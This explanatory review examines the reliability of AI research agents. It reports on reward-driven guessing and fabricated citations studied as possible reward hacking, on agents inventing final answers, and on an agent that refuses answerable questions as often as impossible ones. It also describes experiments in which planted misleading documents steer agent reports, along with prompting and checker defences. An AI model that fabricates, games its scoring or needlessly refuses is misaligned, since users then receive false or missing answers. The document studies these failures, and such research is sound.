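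Web search makes a correct answer more likely for many questions, but whenever the search fails to settle a question, guessing still scores better than answering "I don't know".

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all of them and got more than three quarters wrong. It still scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which often abstained and made far fewer errors.

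Kalai and colleagues also tested a simple safeguard on four leading models, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. Under right-or-wrong scoring, the safeguard lowered every model's score, from 0.71 to 0.61 for Gemini 3 Pro and from 0.49 to 0.42 for GPT-5. When the prompt announced a scoring rule equivalent to losing a point per error, the safeguard raised all four scores, from 0.46 to 0.55 for Gemini 3 Pro and from 0.18 to 0.30 for GPT-5. A developer who selects models by accuracy would therefore reject a safeguard that reduces errors. But they didn't train any model under either rule, so the experiment can't show how much the scoring has contributed to today's guessing.

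Citations offer a more direct test, because an evaluator who counts references without opening them will reward invented ones. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) put 900 questions to base models, which are trained only to predict text, and to versions of the same models with later training. The fabrication rate was 4.8% in the base models and 56.7% in the later-trained ones. Asking for citations raised the rate sharply in the later-trained models but generally not in the base models, and the two effects differed by 41.5 percentage points. This is worrying for research agents because their job is to cite sources.

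However, this doesn't prove that the reward causes the fabrication. Before collecting any data, Naboulsi predicted that fabrication would rise most on the questions where it was most tempting, and it did not. Later training also teaches models to follow instructions, so they may invent references because the user asked for some. Only an experiment that changes the reward during training could separate these explanations.

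#### Could better scoring fix it?

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the incentive argument. A transformer, the type of network behind these models, must always produce a next word, and they argue that it can't detect when it lacks the facts. On this view, new scoring rules could change how a model phrases its answers but not enable it to recognise when to abstain. They propose an outside program that checks each claim against a structured store of facts and blocks those it can't confirm, and they report that it prevented every false answer in their tests.

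A model can answer "I don't know" instead of guessing. Researchers disagree about whether it can do so on the right occasions, but the evidence suggests that it partly can. The four models in the SimpleQA experiment abstained more often when the prompt set a higher threshold, and inconsistencies among a model's own answers were a useful sign of error. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), a paper on how users judge reliability, cites evidence that larger models are reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions.

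These signals are far from perfect. With penalties of three or nine points per error, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have scored higher by never answering. Better scoring can probably reduce guessing but not eliminate it. Ackermann and Emanuilov's argument for outside checks therefore still holds, although their own checker needs a store of established facts, and research agents mostly work on questions that no such store covers.

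### Four types of error in DeepHalluBench

A model's tendency to guess doesn't explain where in a run the errors appear. Zhan and colleagues built a benchmark, DeepHalluBench, that checks the agent's plans and notes as well as its report. They sort errors into four types, which the drone question can illustrate:

- **Grounding:** the agent fabricates or misattributes a claim, for example by writing that the minister has confirmed the May date.
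- **Noise-induced:** the agent retrieves useful evidence and leaves it unused. It finds the law firm's note but relies only on the official timetable.
- **Intent:** the agent departs from the request. It looks for a press announcement, although the user asked about publication in the gazette.
- **Propagation:** the agent bases a later step on an earlier hallucination. Having written that the minister confirmed May, it searches only for what firms must do from June.

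Zhan and colleagues use "hallucination" in a broader sense than the one defined earlier. They include noise-induced and intent errors, which can occur even when every sentence in a report is supported.

#### How the check works

1. Software reconstructs the run from the agent's web page. A language model then splits the question into separate requirements, the plans into single actions, and the notes and report into single claims. In 20 runs that people also checked, the average was about 155 actions and 286 claims.
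2. For each claim, a program searches the retrieved documents and picks the five most relevant passages. A small model that recognises when one text implies another accepts the clearest cases, and an LLM judge decides the rest.
3. If a claim in the report fails, the judge classes it as a misattribution or a fabrication by the rule given earlier. If a claim in the notes fails, the judge compares it with earlier supported claims, since it may be a reasonable inference from them.
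4. The judge compares each action with the question, the previous actions and the relevant findings, and marks actions that stray from the request or rest on a hallucination. Any requirement that no action addressed counts as neglected.

Unused evidence needs a separate measure. A program groups similar passages and ranks the groups by their relevance to the question. Each group that the agent ignored then receives a penalty:

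penalty = (passages in the group × lower-ranked groups the agent used) / rank

If the agent ignores a top-ranked group of three passages and uses two less relevant groups, the penalty is 3 × 2 / 1 = 6. If it ignores a third-ranked group of three passages and uses a single less relevant group, the penalty is 3 × 1 / 3 = 1. The noise score is the total penalty divided by an estimate of the worst possible total, so it runs from 0 to 1.

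The claim checker agreed with human labels on 95.2% of claims in a general fact-checking test and 87.3% in a scientific one. Two annotators checked the rest of the procedure by reviewing the 20 runs by hand. They found discrepancies in 71% of the items in the first round and about 4% in the third, after revisions to the prompts. They seem to have used the same 20 runs in every round, so the discrepancy rate on new runs is probably higher. The judge was also told to accept doubtful claims, which makes the grounding rates somewhat low.

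#### Results for six agents

| Agent | Fabricated claims | Misattributed claims | Noise score | Straying actions | Neglected requirements | Actions built on a hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 11.0% | 11.0% | 0.28 | 0.4% | 18.8% | 1.1% |
| OpenAI | 14.6% | 7.5% | 0.31 | 3.9% | 4.2% | 0.6% |
| Perplexity | 9.8% | 12.2% | 0.39 | 3.1% | 18.4% | 0.2% |
| Qwen | 11.5% | 11.4% | 0.24 | 1.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |
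| Grok | 15.1% | 12.6% | 0.48 | – | – | – |
| Salesforce (open-source) | 10.6% | 21.4% | 0.10 | 2.2% | 28.5% | 0.9% |

Grok's web page doesn't show the agent's plans, so Zhan and colleagues could not score them. No agent does best on every measure. Salesforce's agent has the lowest noise score, perhaps because it retrieves less and so has less to overlook, but it misattributes the most claims and neglects the most requirements.

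Zhan and colleagues picked tasks that provoke errors, so these figures don't estimate how often agents go wrong in ordinary use. They had two other open-source agents attempt 322 candidate tasks, kept the 75 with the highest error scores (25 from each of three collections), and added 25 questions that have no answer. An agent that fabricates 11% of its claims on these tasks would probably fabricate a smaller share in everyday work.

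#### Questions without an answer

Zhan and colleagues made the 25 unanswerable questions by altering a detail, such as a date, in answerable ones so that nothing could satisfy all the conditions. The only correct response is to report that there is no answer. The researchers mixed these with 25 difficult but answerable questions and ran each question twice, counting it as correct if the answer was right in either run.

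The last column below is calculated from each agent's overall refusal rate and does not appear in the paper. Its figures could be off by a few questions because of the double runs.

| Agent | Answerable: correct | Unanswerable: correctly refused | Answerable: wrongly refused (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 12% | 0% | 28% |
| OpenAI | 28% | 28% | 16% |
| Perplexity | 16% | 32% | 52% |
| Qwen | 0% | 72% | 48% |
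| Grok | 24% | 8% | 12% |
| Salesforce | 0% | 80% | 80% |

Salesforce's agent refused most hard questions. It refused answerable and unanswerable ones equally often and got none of the answerable ones right, so its high refusal rate on unanswerable questions doesn't show that it can recognise them. Zhan and colleagues say that only OpenAI's and Perplexity's agents can tell the two kinds of question apart. In the derived figures, however, Perplexity's agent refused more answerable questions than unanswerable ones. OpenAI's agent refused seven unanswerable questions and about four answerable ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

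The results also fit the argument about incentives. A right-or-wrong test with only answerable questions would rank Gemini's agent above Salesforce's, but it would not show that Gemini's agent answered all 25 impossible questions. Zhan and colleagues also found that, in failed runs with no detectable error before the end, Salesforce's agent tended to report that it had found nothing, while the commercial agents often made up a final answer.

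#### Early and repeated evidence

The agents used fewer passages from the later stages of a run, and their noise scores tended to rise then, even when the later searches returned more relevant documents. Zhan and colleagues call this an "anchor effect" and suggest that early findings fill the agent's working context. They repeated 20 questions after replacing GPT-4o with the stronger GPT-5 in Salesforce's agent. Their measure of early use barely changed, from 38.9% to 39.4%. This suggests that the effect comes more from the agent's design than from the model, though the sample was small and covered only one system. In the drone example, an agent that begins with the ministry's pages may give little weight to the law firm's note if it finds the note late.

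The agents also tended to ignore evidence that appeared only once or twice. Zhan and colleagues examined the most relevant quarter of the groups in each run and found that the agents ignored 83.6% of the small groups and 74.4% of the large ones. All six agents ignored a larger share of the small groups. The researchers infer that agents prefer repeated evidence.

A simpler explanation is the scoring rule, which counts a group as used if the agent drew on any one of its passages. Larger groups therefore have more chances to count. If an agent picked passages at random and used one in five, it would use 20% of groups with one passage and 49% of groups with three, without preferring repetition. The study therefore doesn't show that the agent prefers repeated information. Either way, a fact that appears on only one page is more likely to be left out. If ten news sites copy the ministry's timetable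 and one law firm has checked the ministry's record, the agent is more likely to use the timetable than the law firm's findings.

#### How often one error leads to another

Zhan and colleagues describe a "domino effect", in which early hallucinations cause later ones, but their measurements suggest that this is rare in planning. Between 0.2% and 1.8% of actions were based on an earlier hallucination, which is fewer than three in a run of 155 actions.

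The evidence for the domino effect comes from a graph that links each error to an earlier one it could have followed from. The graph covers only three agents, because the others don't show enough of their notes. For Gemini's and OpenAI's agents, more than 57% of the errors that started a chain occurred in the first third of the run. But the graph links two false claims whenever the earlier one implies the later one, so it also links them when an agent repeats itself or misreads the same page twice. The safest reading is that early errors often reappear in later text but rarely redirect the search.

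### Which component introduces the mistake

Many research agents are teams of agents. A searcher condenses the pages it finds, a researcher turns the results into notes, and an orchestrator directs the work and assembles the report. Some systems add a planner, or a reporter that writes the chapters. Hirsch and colleagues looked for the source of errors in three open-source systems of this kind: Nvidia's AI-Q, ModelScope's MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit.

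Their method compares a component's output only with what that component received. If the researcher repeats a false statement from the searcher, the error counts as the searcher's. A sentence fails if the input doesn't support it, if it relies on input without a citation, or if it drops any of the citations it should carry. The method's verdicts matched human annotators' on 76% of 50 sentences, so small differences between components mean little. The figures below are the share of sampled sentences or extracts with a mistake.

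| Component | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searcher, extracts from one document | 3.8% | 6.4% | – |
| Searcher, summaries | 62.0% | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Researcher | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Reporter | – | 61.6% | – |
| Planner | 22.0% | – | – |
| Orchestrator | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

AI-Q's searcher summarises all the documents from a query together, while the other two summarise one document at a time. This probably accounts for much of the gap in the second row.

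Many faulty notes never reach the report, so Hirsch and colleagues also traced the errors in the finished text back to their source. In AI-Q, 84.7% came from the orchestrator, even though it makes far fewer mistakes per sentence than the researcher. The orchestrator accounted for 52.6% of these errors in MS-Agent and 100% in TrajectoryKit. About 30% of the orchestrator's errors in AI-Q were hallucinations, and the rest were missing or incomplete citations.

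The tracing rule inflates the orchestrator's share because it works backwards from the report and stops at the first component that made a mistake. If the researcher invents a claim and the orchestrator then leaves off the citation, the rule attributes the error entirely to the orchestrator. The 84.7% is better read as the share of errors the orchestrator contributed to than as the share that a perfect orchestrator would prevent.

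The strength of the model in each role may matter more than the role itself. AI-Q and MS-Agent use their strongest models as orchestrators and weaker ones in the roles below. TrajectoryKit uses one small model for every role, and 95% of the errors in its reports were hallucinations, often an invented precise statistic attributed to a real source. Hirsch and colleagues offer this only as a likely explanation, because they did not run one system with the same model in every role and then change that model.

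In a test on 50 questions, two small repairs to AI-Q each raised the share of claims supported by their citations by about five percentage points, from 64.5% to just under 70%. One repair gave the orchestrator extracts from the original pages instead of the researcher's notes. The other added an instruction to the orchestrator's prompt not to use information without a citation. The quality scores of the reports hardly changed. The standard errors are three to four points, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

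### False conclusions from misleading documents

An agent can also reach a false conclusion without hallucinating if it accurately repeats a false source. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, measured how often this happens by placing credible-looking but false documents among the material that agents could retrieve for 100 research tasks. They tested two open-source agents, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each with three models, and counted a failure only if the report adopted the false conclusion as its own, not if it just mentioned or rebutted it.

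No report reached the false conclusion without the documents, but an average of 54.7% did when one document was available. Gemini Deep Research, which could also search the live web, adopted the conclusion in 27% of reports with one document and 54% with three. Because the experimenters supplied the documents, these figures measure how often agents adopt the conclusion when such documents are available, not how often agents encounter them on the open web.

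Timing made a large difference. The open-source agents adopted the false conclusion in 40.5% of reports when the document entered before the research began, 44.2% when it entered midway and 85.5% when it entered just before the final writing. This seems to conflict with DeepHalluBench, where the agents used early evidence more heavily. Late documents probably had more effect because no searches followed them, whereas later searches could contradict or crowd out an early document.

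Zhu and colleagues kept only documents that five models with web access had each judged misleading, and those five included all three models inside the open-source agents. A model that had rejected a document when asked to check it could still rely on the same document when writing a report.

Explicit checking helped, but unevenly. Without any defence, the false conclusion appeared in 60% to 76% of DeerFlow's reports, depending on the model. Prompting the agent to treat retrieved information as unverified until it found corroboration cut this to 37% to 57%. Having a second agent check the finished report claim by claim instead cut it to 20% to 58%. With both defences, the range was 15% to 62%. For one of the three models, the combination did worse than either defence alone, possibly because the second agent searched the same material and could find the misleading document again.

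## How prompt wording changes summaries and probabilities

An agent's answer can change even when the available evidence stays the same, because the user has worded the request differently. Four kinds of change are common, shown here for the drone question:

| Change | Example | Effect on the question |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "Is the ministry going to adopt the drone noise limit before 1 July?" | None |
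| Format or order | The user lists "no" before "yes", or asks for a decimal instead of a percentage | None |
| Leading or audience cue | "The report is for residents who need reassurance that the limit is coming" | Hints at the answer the user wants |
| Added context | The user pastes in the trade newspaper's article | Adds evidence |

Only paraphrases and changes of format or order test prompt sensitivity in the strict sense, because they leave the question unchanged. A hint about the wanted answer shouldn't change the probability either, since the ministry's decision doesn't depend on who reads the report. New evidence often should change the probability, so the test for new evidence is whether the forecast improves.

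### Paraphrases

In *Measuring LLMs' Sensitivity to Paraphrased Opinion Prompts*, Alhetelah and Ahmad (2026) asked five models 200 opinion questions and five paraphrases of each question. People had checked that the paraphrases kept the original meaning. The models could answer only "yes", "no" or "neither". DeepSeek Reasoner and Gemini 2.0 Flash were the most stable, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B were more sensitive to the phrasing. Alhetelah and Ahmad conclude that training and reasoning design matter more than size, but the five models differ in all three, so comparing them can't show which factor matters most.

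Takayama, Ohagi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Effect of Question Wording Variations on Answer Consistency*, found that models did especially badly when an antonym replaced a word in a yes-or-no question. A model that answers yes to "Is this flight legal?" should answer no to "Is this flight illegal?", so the test also checks whether the model handles the reversal. LLM judges have the same weakness. In a test of 14 judges described in *Reporting Under Pressure* (2026), some were inconsistent in as many as 66% of cases when asked about the same content with a positively and then a negatively worded question.

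The best evidence on paraphrases comes from *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026), which tested seven models on 240 invented decisions about health, money, careers and legal rights. The study described the odds in two equivalent ways, such as a 60% chance of success or a 40% chance of not succeeding, and the models advised "yes", "no" or "uncertain". Overall, their advice changed with the wording in 32.4% of cases. The rate was 21.6% for Qwen3-VL, 22.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 33.4% for GPT-5 and 63.3% for GPT-4o-mini, with the other models in between.

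The advice switched directly between yes and no in only 0.6% of cases. Nearly all the changes were into or out of "uncertain", and in at least 92% of them the advice was more cautious when the prompt gave the chance of failure. A user who always describes risks as chances of failure therefore gets advice that is biased towards caution.

Zhang and colleagues also measured sampling noise, which many studies of wording leave out. They rewrote 32 of the decisions in a conversational style and ran each version three times on three models. Two runs disagreed in 7.1% of comparisons when the wording was the same and in 34.3% when it differed. Stating both probabilities in the prompt cut the disagreement between wordings to 6.7%, about the same as the sampling noise. Telling the models to work out both probabilities and rely on them cut it only to 22.8%. These figures measure only consistency, because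 Zhang and colleagues did not judge which advice was right.

Models look less reliable when tests search for the worst paraphrase. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) uses a model to generate several paraphrases of factual questions that other models have already answered correctly. For many of these questions, at least one paraphrase led to a wrong answer. Stronger models made fewer errors on any single paraphrase, but they also failed on some of the worst ones.

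### Format and order

The chance of drawing a red marble from a bag of 98 blue and 99 red ones is about 50%. In *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4o this scenario and let it complete a sentence about the draw. GPT-4o assigned the word "red" a probability of 99.7%. The researchers repeated the test with 12 models and 55 pairs of colours, using each pair in both orders and with many different numbers of marbles.

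The order in which the prompt listed the colours often mattered more than the number of marbles of each. GPT-4o-mini often picked the first colour, however many marbles of each there were, and Llama-3.1-8B often picked the second. The effect also depended on the colour names, as GPT-4o-mini tended to choose the other colour when "white" came second but the more numerous colour when "white" came first. A simple rule that always gives 70% to the more numerous colour was better calibrated than every model.

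Lovering and colleagues measured the probability of a model's next word, which is not the same as a probability it states after reasoning. A research agent that can calculate before answering would probably divide 99 by 197 and answer 50%. The result applies more directly when a model has to choose from a list without reasoning first. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier.

### Leading questions and audience cues

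Takayama and colleagues also added phrases that invite agreement, much as "isn't it?" does in conversation. Many models became more likely to answer "yes". The researchers found some of this tendency in models that had only learned to predict text, and later training did not fully remove it.

A question can also lead a model by naming an answer. *FramingQA* (2026) asks about the same fact in two ways, one naming the correct option and the other a wrong one. Its questions cover law, medicine, finance and robotics. The models gave inconsistent answers even though the evidence stayed the same. In the drone example, where the ministry's notice gives May, a user might ask "Is May the planned month?" or "Is March the planned month?"

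Political wording has a similar effect. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) found that answers moved towards the position signalled by a loaded term or a built-in assumption. The assumptions shifted the answers of three commercial models by 0.34 to 0.92 when the models chose from fixed options and by 0.70 to 1.79 when they wrote freely. The free-text results are more relevant to research reports but harder to interpret, because a model that discusses the user's assumption at length may score as leaning towards it without endorsing it.

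There is much less evidence on how audience cues affect stated probabilities. In one informal test, GPT-4o estimated the chance that researchers would solve AI alignment before 2040. The prompt described the reader as a researcher or a policy-maker, and in half the conditions it also told the model to reassure this reader. Asking for reassurance raised the estimate by nearly 30% (probably percentage points) for both audiences. The test used one question, one old model and eight runs per condition, so it is a reason to test audience cues properly but does not show how large their effect usually is.

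### Added context

More evidence doesn't always improve a forecast. In *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, Karkar and Chopra (2026) gave GPT-5, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 150 questions from prediction markets, 25 in each of six fields. The models answered once from the question alone and once with up to ten news snippets from before the question was created. The table shows the share of yes-or-no answers that were correct, averaged across the four models.

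| Field | Question only | With news |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | 47% | 59% |
| Sports | 52% | 59% |
| Politics | 67% | 68% |
| Geopolitics | 85% | 80% |
| Technology | 68% | 58% |
| Entertainment | 63% | 49% |
| All fields | 64% | 62% |

Overall, the news made almost no difference. It may have helped in finance and hurt in entertainment, but a 12-point change is only three of 25 questions per model, and all four models answered the same questions.

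In two individual cases, adding news to the prompt changed a correct forecast into a wrong one. One question asked whether American tariffs on China would be above 150% by the end of June 2025. Without news, a model answered no with 85% confidence. After reading headlines that such a rise was likely, it answered yes with 65% confidence, which was wrong. Another question asked whether applications to MATS would open in March. The model first took MATS to be an academic programme and correctly answered yes. When the prompt included articles from the news search about the Mid-America Trucking Show, the model took MATS to be that event and answered no.

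Karkar and Chopra also report Brier scores, but at least some of these can't be right. Without news, GPT-4.1 answered 88% of the geopolitics questions correctly and got a Brier score of 0.40. If its probabilities had matched its answers, its score could have been no worse than 0.34, which it would get by being 50% confident in every right answer and 100% confident in every wrong one. The most likely explanation is that Karkar and Chopra sometimes scored confidence in "no" as a probability of "yes".

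Context can also mislead an agent that does its own searches. *DeepRewind* (2026) gave research agents claims at the start of a run. When the early evidence supported the planted claim, a baseline agent running GPT-4o avoided adopting it without independent support in only 43.8% of runs. *Belief Propagation in LLM World Models* (2026) uses the same sensitivity to measure the slant of a text by how far it moves a model's probabilities.

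### Prompts meant to improve forecasts

Users often add instructions on how to think, hoping for better forecasts. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) compared 37 such instructions with a plain request for a probability. Four models answered 100 questions about events that took place after their training data ended. The table shows some of the estimated changes in Brier score, where a negative number is an improvement.

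| Added instruction | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|
| Consider in how many of 100 similar cases the event would happen | −0.014 |
| Start from how often similar events happened in the past | −0.011 |
| Reason step by step | −0.011 |
| Be wary of overconfidence | 0.000 |
| Use Bayesian reasoning (update a starting probability on each piece of evidence) | +0.030 |
| Propose several forecasts, evaluate them and select one | +0.033 |

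In the main analysis, only the last two instructions differed from the plain request by more than chance would explain, and both made the forecasts worse. A simpler analysis, which ignored that the same questions and models recurred, found small gains from three instructions, including the first two in the table. In a second study with six models, Schoenegger and colleagues tried 18 longer prompts, including combinations of the more promising instructions, prompts written by AI companies' own tools, and prompts from earlier research. None reliably helped, and the only clear effect was a harmful increase of 0.023 from a prompt by expert human forecasters that asks for the odds under several different conditions.

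The differences in Brier score understate how much the prompts changed the probabilities. Over the same 100 questions, the average forecast was 38.4% with a prompt that combined past rates with the 100 similar cases, and 50% with the expert forecasters' prompt. The two prompts' Brier scores differed by only about 0.027, but the gap between 38% and 50% may matter to a user deciding whether to act.

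All of these models are old and were weak forecasters. Their average Brier scores ranged from 0.207 to 0.227, only a little better than the 0.25 from answering 50% to every question. Stronger models might use the instructions better or need them less.

### Do the tests exaggerate the problem?

Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* that much of the sensitivity to prompt wording comes from vague test prompts. A typical test of this kind shows the model a film review without explaining the task, then checks whether "positive" or "negative" is the more likely next word. Both words may be very unlikely, so small changes to the prompt can change which one is more likely.

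Pecher and colleagues compared ten minimal prompts with ten that stated the task and the permitted answers, using five small models on seven sets of questions. On multiple-choice questions, accuracy varied by 20% to 30% across the minimal prompts but by only 2% to 3% across the others. On one set of news articles, stating the task and the permitted answers lowered accuracy. Adding a few solved examples to the prompt and using versions of the models trained to follow instructions removed most of the remaining sensitivity to wording.

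In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) attribute prompt sensitivity to the way answers are marked. Many tests require an exact form of answer, so a correct answer in other words gets no credit. They tested seven models with 12 prompt templates. On one set of science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 had a standard deviation across the templates of 28 percentage points under the usual automatic marking, but 0.5 points when an LLM judge compared meanings.

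Both objections are convincing for average accuracy, which is what matters when ranking models. But a user with a single question needs a stable answer, and average accuracy can stay the same when changes in individual answers cancel out. Hua and colleagues had people mark the answers to 50 questions from each of six tests. For 27% of the questions, the answers were right under some of the 12 templates and wrong under others. This share was 12% for short factual questions and 48% for very difficult science questions, which suggests that wording matters most when a model is unsure of the answer, as it usually is in forecasting.

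Zhang and colleagues found that changing the wording of a prompt changed the advice far more often than rerunning the same prompt did. Vague prompts and strict marking cannot explain this result either, because the prompts set out the decision and the three permitted answers, and a valid answer needed no interpretation.

#### Are people any more consistent?

If people react to wording as models do, a model that imitates human text may just be reproducing human behaviour. In *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, Li, Papay and Klinger (2025) gave people and five models the same variations of an instruction to rate how offensive a text is or to name the emotion in it. Ten people judged each text under each wording, and each model answered 100 times.

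In Li and colleagues' study, people and models both changed their answers when the instruction offered a different set of labels, which is reasonable because new labels change the question. The difference between them was clearest for changes that should not matter, with spelling mistakes and a reversed order of labels affecting the models more than people. The study tested only small and medium-sized open models, on matters of taste, so it does not show how people and models compare on forecasts.

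Models also seem to react more strongly than people to slanted news. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) used models to simulate people answering a survey after reading differently framed stories about crime, terrorism, health care and economic policy. In the original experiments, the framing moved real people's opinions by an average of 0.10 standard deviations. When the simulated people were described only by their demographics, it moved their opinions by 0.64 with Qwen and 0.45 with Gemma. More detailed personas reduced the shifts to between 0.31 and 0.48, which is still roughly three to five times the shift in real people.

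### Rewording a request for a whole report

Most of this research uses short answers. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, come closest to testing the effect on full reports. They first collected 203 pairs of initial and final requests from three junior researchers who had used a research agent. In 176 pairs, the final request added information, most often a limit such as a period or place (45%), a technical term (37%) or a preference about the answer (33%).

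Wen and colleagues then removed the same kinds of detail from benchmark questions and gave both versions to three agents, one of them GPT-5.4 with search tools. The vaguer questions are broader than the originals, so they are not paraphrases, but the test is realistic because users do leave these details out.

The reports met fewer of the original requirements, even when only the limits or the technical terms were missing from the prompt. Some of this loss was unavoidable, because the judge marked the reports against details that the agents had never seen. The citations were affected much less. With every kind of detail removed, the share of cited documents that supported their claims fell by 2.1 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and rose by 0.5 for another agent, DR Tulu, and neither change was statistically significant. A user who asks a vague question may therefore get a report that is well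 supported by its sources but doesn't answer the question they had in mind.

In most runs, the agents showed no sign of noticing that anything was missing. When they did notice, they usually stated an assumption and carried on without asking the user. Wen and colleagues traced each word in the agents' search queries and found that, when information was missing, more words came from outside the request, earlier searches and retrieved documents. The agents were probably filling the gaps from memory.

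A small change to a search query can greatly change the results. In *RE-Searcher*, Fu, Mei and colleagues (2025) replaced, added or removed a single word in agents' queries and compared the search results before and after, on a scale where 1 means the same content. Many pairs scored below 0.6. Paraphrasing the user's question could therefore change a report, by leading the agent to use slightly different search terms and find different pages.

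Agents also vary their searches when the prompt stays the same, so a test of rewording has to account for a lot of noise. Pykälä and Kaski (2026), in *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System*, gave Google's deep research agent the same cybersecurity prompt ten times. They measured the overlap between each pair of reports as the number of items in both divided by the number in either. The typical overlap was 0.12 for named entities, such as companies, products and hacker groups, and about 0.01 for cited web addresses. With about 160 entities and 80 addresses per report, two reports would typically share about 35 entities and one or two addresses.

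The overlap was higher for hacker groups and countries, which form short, well-known lists, than for products and techniques. Pykälä and Kaski used one prompt, so other topics may give different figures, and two web addresses can lead to the same information. Still, the result rules out the common practice of judging a prompt by running two versions once each and comparing the reports, because most of the differences would have appeared even if the prompt had not changed. In *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025), identical prompts also gave very different reports, with Gemini citing 23 to 44 papers and ChatGPT 15 to 25.

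### Separating wording from noise

A user who runs each wording several times can calculate how much of the variation comes from the wording. Suppose the user words the drone question in five equivalent ways and runs each ten times. The average estimates are 22%, 25%, 30%, 35% and 38%, and the estimates from any one wording have a standard deviation of 4 percentage points.

1. The overall average is 30%. The five averages differ from it by −8, −5, 0, 5 and 8 points, so their variance is (64 + 25 + 0 + 25 + 64) / 4 = 44.5, a standard deviation of 6.7 points.
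2. Sampling noise accounts for a little of this. A single run has a noise variance of 4² = 16, so the average of ten runs has 16 / 10 = 1.6, a standard deviation of 1.3 points. If the wording made no difference, the five averages would differ by about that much.
3. The rest is due to wording: 44.5 − 1.6 = 42.9, a standard deviation of about 6.5 points.

A single run of a single wording has a total variance of 42.9 + 16 = 58.9, and wording contributes 73% of it. For k wordings with m runs each, the expected squared error of the overall average is

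wording variance / k + noise variance / (k × m)

Here "error" means the distance from the average that the user would get over all equivalent wordings. Fifty runs can be divided up in several ways:

| Fifty runs | Part from wording | Part from noise | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wording, 50 runs | 42.9 | 0.3 | 6.6 points |
| Five wordings, 10 runs each | 8.6 | 0.3 | 3.0 points |
| Fifty wordings, 1 run each | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.1 points |

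The average of 50 runs of one wording would typically be 6.6 points off, even though its margin of error from noise between runs would be only about half a point.

The calculation assumes that the five wordings are a fair sample of the ways to ask the question. Five wordings also give only a rough estimate of the spread. If the effects of wording follow a bell curve, the observed spread of 6.7 points is compatible with a true spread of about 4 to 19 points. Averaging over wordings does not remove any bias that they all share.

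Long research runs are expensive, so the user may not be able to afford 50 of them. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) used 64 runs per question for most agents but only eight for a deep research model, because of the cost. With the variances above, eight runs of one wording would leave a typical error of 6.7 points, compared with 2.7 for one run of each of eight wordings. However, with only one run of each wording, the user could not tell how much of the spread came from wording and how much from noise.

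## How adversarial review works and what it removes

In adversarial review, another agent, or the same model in a fresh context, looks for faults in a draft's claims before anyone accepts it. Averaging over runs and wordings makes an agent's probability estimates more stable, but it can't remove a false claim that every run repeats. Most of the measured gains from adversarial review come from medical quizzes and software. Fewer tests have used research reports, and their results are mixed.

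### From draft to decision

For the drone report, a review could go as follows:

1. The agent writes a draft. It states that the minister has confirmed the May date, and credits the three-in-ten figure to the ministry's notice.
2. A reviewer objects to both claims, and also to the consultation's closing date, which is correct.
3. The reviewer has to support each objection by quoting a passage that contradicts the draft, or by reporting that no retrieved page supports it. The objection to the closing date fails, because the notice gives 31 January.
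4. The agent deletes the minister's confirmation and credits the figure to the law firm.
5. A person or a fixed rule decides whether to accept the new draft.

The third step is needed because a reviewer told to find faults will also report some that don't exist. *ReviewGrounder* (2026), a system for reviewing scientific papers, requires every major criticism to include something a reader can check, such as a section name or a short quotation. A criticism without such support must be rephrased as a question.

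*EviGraph* (2026), a system that writes research papers, releases a draft only if the reviewer has no issues left and a program can trace every substantive claim and reported value. If a serious issue remains after a set number of rounds, the system marks the run as incomplete. A user can also accept claims one at a time. In *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a study of papers written by AI agents, a cautious checker could certify 23% of the claims, leaving the other 77% for people to check. It was right about more than 90% of the claims it certified.

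How many errors a review finds depends heavily on how strict the reviewer is. *One note in three* (2026) examined AI-written medical notes. A panel of adversarial checkers upheld 24.6% of 395 alleged fabrications but only 6.1% of 1,284 alleged omissions. A fabrication is easier to confirm, because deciding whether a missing fact belonged in the note takes judgement. On a sample of the same allegations, the panel upheld between 2.8% and 30.8%, depending on the type of error, while a lenient reviewer upheld between 63.0% and 94.3%.

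### What the reviewer sees

A reviewer that has read the agent's notes may repeat the agent's mistakes. If the agent wrote that the minister confirmed May, the reviewer may treat this as settled. Reviewing in a fresh context, without the notes, should prevent this. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested the idea on 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts in Korean, each with five planted errors. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote them all, then reviewed them under four conditions. The F1 scores below reward finding planted errors and penalise false alarms.

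| Review by the same model | F1 |
|---|---|
| Fresh session, sees only the text | 28.6% |
| Same session, first review | 27.1% |
| Fresh session, sees the text and the original request | 23.8% |
| Same session, second review | 21.7% |

Only the last row differs from the first by more than chance would explain. Song originally reported that a fresh session also beat a single review in the same session, but withdrew that claim after an audit. In one run, 92% of the descriptions of findings appeared word for word in the script that created the result files, so Song could not confirm that the model had written them. A fresh session therefore looks better than asking again in the same session, but its advantage over a single self-review is unproven.

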